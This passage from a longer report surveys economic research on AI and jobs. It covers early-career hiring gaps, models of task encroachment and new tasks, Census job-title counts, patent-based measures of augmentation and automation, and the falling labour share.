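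The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, much as French employment polarized because fewer people entered routine jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate their tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers. Little of the adjustment came through base pay.

The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it narrowed when they allowed for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern was stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call the results descriptive, not causal. In *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese article about the revision, 冷眸 (2026) adds that the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for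 each firm's overall hiring. That weakens the earlier 16% estimate, which relied on a similar adjustment.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

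They found no spike in graduate unemployment in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but have not searched recently raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026.

Both results can be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager adds to the gap in the payroll study but is not unemployed. The survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest rise in unemployment. Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a slow decline in the number of graduates entering particular occupations.

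*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

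### Tasks before jobs

Total employment may have held up partly because AI takes over tasks before it takes over jobs. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make this argument in their book *Messy Jobs*, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) illustrates it with radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the report.

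The radiology example has the same weakness as the bank-teller example. Demand also grew for a reason unrelated to the machines, since an ageing population needs more scans. Even if AI automates tasks before whole jobs, it may still automate the jobs later. Firms can also hire fewer beginners without abolishing any occupation if AI does the tasks that beginners used to do.

Beginners also learn from those tasks. *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Autor and six co-authors tested how an AI drafting assistant affected the skill of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The researchers gave the assistant to a random two-thirds of the lawyers. After 90 days, access to it had raised the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, as scored by graders who did not know which lawyers had used it. But when the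 researchers took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgement, only those with at least seven years in practice had improved on average. Google made the tool, paid for the study and employed all six of Autor's co-authors.

Autor said in a June 2026 discussion, summarised in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, that he did not foresee a world in which judgement, empathy and know-how were worth nothing. He told Lichtenberg in October that he was less worried about a large net loss of jobs than about AI destroying some specialties while creating others. The people who lose the old careers, he said, are generally not those who can take up the new ones.

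## New kinds of work since 1940

If the set of tasks in the economy is fixed and machines keep taking over more of them, people will have less and less to do. Economists call this process task encroachment, and Susskind (2017) works out its consequences in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*.

### Task encroachment and new tasks

Susskind accepts Autor's argument that machines raise the value of the tasks they cannot do. He doubts that people will always be the ones to do those tasks. In his model, every product needs two tasks. "Traditional" machines do one of them, and either a worker or an "advanced" machine does the other. Let *s* be the part of a product's price that pays for the second task, and *p* the fraction of products for which a worker does it. The labour share, meaning the part of total income that workers receive, is then

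*s* × *p*

Suppose *s* is 0.6. Workers receive 60% of income if they do the second task for every product, but if advanced machines take over that task for half the products, workers receive 30%. Better traditional machines don't change workers' share. But as investors accumulate advanced machines, *p* falls towards zero, and so do wages in the full version of the model.

Susskind supports the idea with a list of tasks that economists had thought safe from automation. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane cited driving as a task that computers could not readily take over, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013, Autor and David Dorn said much the same about waiting tables. Later that year, two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets that let customers order and pay without a waiter.

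The model assumes that nobody ever invents a new task for people to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, drop that assumption. They line up tasks from those that machines do best to those that people do best. *I* marks how far along the line machines can go, and *N* marks the newest task. In the simplest version of their model the labour share is

*N* − *I*

If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. Automation that raises *I* to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%, and new tasks that raise *N* to 1.1 bring it back to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the fall the displacement effect and the recovery the reinstatement effect.

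A lower labour share of income need not mean less demand for labour, because automation also cuts costs and so makes the economy larger. Whether workers gain overall depends on how large the savings are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are barely better or cheaper than the workers they replace. New tasks, by contrast, always raise demand for labour in their model.

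American farming shows both effects. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, industry grew and created new kinds of factory and office work, and its labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

### Counting new job titles

The argument over encroachment therefore depends on how much new work appears, which is hard to measure. The best record comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Bureau staff match each answer to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When they keep seeing a job that isn't in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census. The Bureau added "Airplane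 designer" to the index in 1950.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, following the economist Jeffrey Lin's method. They used software and a lot of manual checking to discard titles that merely reworded old ones. "Software applications developer", for example, didn't count as new because the index already had "Software developer".

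The Bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated the numbers. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers held new titles. By this method, about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles that the Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations as existing jobs, including many middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, new titles became much scarcer in middle-paid occupations. New professional jobs made up for the whole decline among workers with college degrees, while low-paid personal and health services provided most of the replacement among workers without degrees. Job polarization therefore reflected both a change in where new work appeared and a loss of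 old work.

### What the 60% figure means

Many new titles mark a speciality that has grown, or a new skill within an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but people had been choosing and serving wine in restaurants long before then. The Bureau had seen too few of them to give them their own title. The popular claim that most of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 therefore overstates the finding.

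The estimate also assumes that every title in an occupation has the same number of workers, but a new title is likely to start with few. In 2026 Autor and colleagues tested this assumption in a follow-up study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* They used confidential answers to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, for 2011 and for 2014 to 2023 to match some 18 million workers' own descriptions of their jobs to the index. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles added since 1970, whereas the older method gives 32.8% for the same titles.

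| Occupation group | Workers in post-1970 titles, older method | Workers in post-1970 titles, own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The older method was close for technicians, too low for health services, and far off for sales. If it overstated employment in all titles added since 1940 by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third rather than 60%. This estimate is rough because the error may be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to gain workers, and because the newer method counts doubtful matches as old work, which makes its figures conservative. But nobody has confirmed the 60% from workers' own descriptions, and the claim that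 most employment is in titles added since 1940 may well be wrong.

Neither figure measures a net gain in jobs. The Bureau does not systematically remove titles that have fallen out of use from its index, since someone may report them again, so researchers cannot use the index to count the kinds of work that have disappeared. New work also does not always add jobs. If a restaurant makes one of its waiters a sommelier, one more person does new work, but total employment stays the same.

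The index does show that the list of tasks is not fixed. Even on the lower count, nearly one worker in five does a job that was too rare or too new to have a title in 1970.

### Augmentation and automation patents

New job titles could result from technology, or they could appear in any occupation that is growing. To distinguish between these explanations, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations.

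The researchers distinguished two kinds of innovation. An augmentation innovation improves or extends what an occupation produces, so they looked for patents similar in meaning to the occupation's job titles. An automation innovation replaces the labour an occupation uses, so they looked for patents similar to descriptions of its tasks in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government reference work. Software converted each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, so it could match a patent with an occupation even when the two texts used different words. The researchers kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

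A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, counts as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, as does a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. Patents for storing confidential data, for instance, tended to help computer scientists and replace billing clerks.

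Occupations with many automation patents usually had many augmentation patents too (the correlation was 0.74 after 1980), which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. But there were enough exceptions to compare them. Lift operators and typesetters faced much more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980, while the reverse was true of industrial engineers after 1980.

New titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation patents. After Autor and colleagues accounted for augmentation, automation patents had no clear relationship with new titles. The lack of a clear relationship fits the theory, in which automation removes tasks without creating new ones. It also partly reflects how the index works, because titles that automation makes obsolete usually stay on the list.

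Trade and the age of the population, as well as technology, affected how much new work appeared. After 1990, import competition from China slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it hit. Those occupations had not been unusually slow to gain new titles in the previous two decades. Changes in the age of the population raised demand for services such as nursing, cleaning and restaurant meals, and new titles followed in these jobs, where patents explain little of the new work.

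### Testing for cause and effect

A link between patents and jobs does not prove that one caused the other. If demand for medical scans rises, hospitals will hire more technicians and inventors will patent more scanners, even if the scanners have no effect on hiring.

Autor and colleagues dealt with this by using breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. They looked for patents whose text differed from those of the previous five years but resembled those of the next ten, and counted the top 10% in each decade as breakthroughs. Breakthroughs in a technology field predicted more patents in that field 20 years later. A surge of ordinary patents did not predict breakthroughs, which suggests that inventors were not simply moving into fields that were already active.

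The researchers then used only the part of each occupation's later patents that the earlier breakthroughs predicted. A breakthrough in 1960 cannot be a response to hiring in 1980, so this part should avoid the problem with the scanners. The method assumes that breakthroughs affect later employment only through the patents that follow them, which nobody can fully check.

On these estimates, 10% more exposure to augmentation raises employment in an occupation by 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more exposure to automation lowers it by 0.42%. Without the breakthrough method, the estimates were a 0.14% rise and a 0.10% fall. Autor and colleagues suspect that errors in matching patents to occupations made those estimates too small.

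The estimates compare occupations within the same industry, not total employment, so subtracting 0.36 from 0.42 doesn't show that technology destroys slightly more jobs than it creates. If employment of engineers grows 1% faster than employment of clerks, engineers may have gained jobs while the number of clerks stayed the same, or clerks may have lost jobs while the number of engineers stayed the same. The estimates also leave out jobs created elsewhere when customers spend the money that machines save them. The evidence therefore supports the view that some innovations create work and others remove it, but it doesn't show which effect is larger for the economy as a whole.

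### The balance after 1980

Autor and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for each half of the period they studied. The table shows how much an occupation's employment changes per decade when its exposure rises by 10%.

| Type of innovation | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Augmentation seems to have become weaker and automation stronger, but the estimates for the earlier period are very imprecise. The margin of error for automation in that period includes both no effect and the larger effect of the later period. The simpler estimates, which don't use the breakthroughs, are more precise and show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Autor and colleagues call their measures "too novel to warrant definitive conclusions" about whether automation has sped up. The measures are also more reliable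 for ranking occupations by exposure than for determining how much exposure each has, so comparing eras is risky.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar result from different data. They measured the change in each American industry's labour share and removed the part that wages and the cost of machinery could explain. They treated any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

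| Annual effect on labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

The two almost cancelled out in the first period, but in the second the difference between them added up to a loss of about 10% of labour demand over 30 years. The method does not directly measure machines or new tasks. It also assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry gained the power to charge higher prices and kept the proceeds as profit, the calculation would count this as displacement. Still, the agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either alone.

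Labour demand slowed mainly because output grew more slowly, not because of displacement. Total pay per head of population grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and 1.33% in the second. Growth in output per head fell from 2.4% to 1.54%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the slowdown. This is evidence against blaming a surge of powerful machines, which should have made output grow faster. It is more consistent with so-so technologies.

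### Who does new work, and what it pays

More new work helps workers only if they can do it. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues found that people in new work were more educated than others, even within the same occupation, industry and county. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than those with only a high school diploma, a large gap given that the average share of workers in new work was 18.3%. City dwellers were also more likely to be in new work than rural residents, employees more likely than the self-employed, and people under 30 slightly more likely than older workers.

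New work also paid better. The raw gap was 15.6 log points (about 17 percent), mostly because new work is more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 1.8 log points (about 2 percent).

Autor and colleagues think the premium is a reward for scarce expertise. If so, it should shrink as more people learn the job. They sorted job titles by age and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to judge which were linked to technology, such as "wind turbine erector", and which were not, such as "drama therapist". The premiums below are in log points, relative to jobs that already had titles in 1970.

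| When the title entered the index | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

The newest job titles pay the most in both columns, and the premium disappears by the third row. But all these wages come from the same recent years, so the older titles may never have paid much more. If premiums do fade, the study cannot show whether this happens because more people acquire the skill or because employers stop wanting it.

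Another possibility is that able people choose new work and would have earned more anyway. To examine this, the researchers followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Those who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1.0 log point more in 1950 than similar workers, after allowing for whether they were in new work in 1950. When the comparison also allowed for their pay in 1940, the advantage fell to 0.7 log points and was barely distinguishable from chance. This is weak evidence that new work taught them something lasting. However, they were more likely than other workers to be in new work in 1950 (19% against 7%).

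### Wartime factories

Government policy can help create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in counties that had not been major manufacturing centres. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not.

The two groups of counties had nearly the same share of workers in new work in 1940. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Almost all of the difference came from job titles linked to technology. Workers who had lived in those counties before the plants opened were also 0.4 points more likely to be in new work by 1950.

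The effect is small compared with a national average of about 7%, and total employment grew much faster in these counties than elsewhere, so most of the extra jobs had existing titles. But the comparison is clearer evidence of cause and effect than the patent data. It also suggests that how much new work appears depends partly on what governments and firms choose to build.

### The labour share

The labour share held roughly steady for much of the twentieth century but has fallen recently. Autor and colleagues put the American decline between 2000 and 2020 at about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of the share, in businesses outside farming. If new tasks had fully offset automation, the share should have stayed roughly steady.

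The decline in the labour share fits the evidence that automation has outpaced new work, but doesn't prove that it has, because higher profit margins would also reduce the share. A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay either. If the labour share falls by a tenth while income per person rises by a fifth, workers' income per person still grows by 8%.

In theory this could continue indefinitely. In *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray start from the fact that people can keep accumulating machines but cannot copy themselves. In their model, as in Susskind's, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Real wages could still keep rising forever, because the economy may grow faster than labour's share shrinks.
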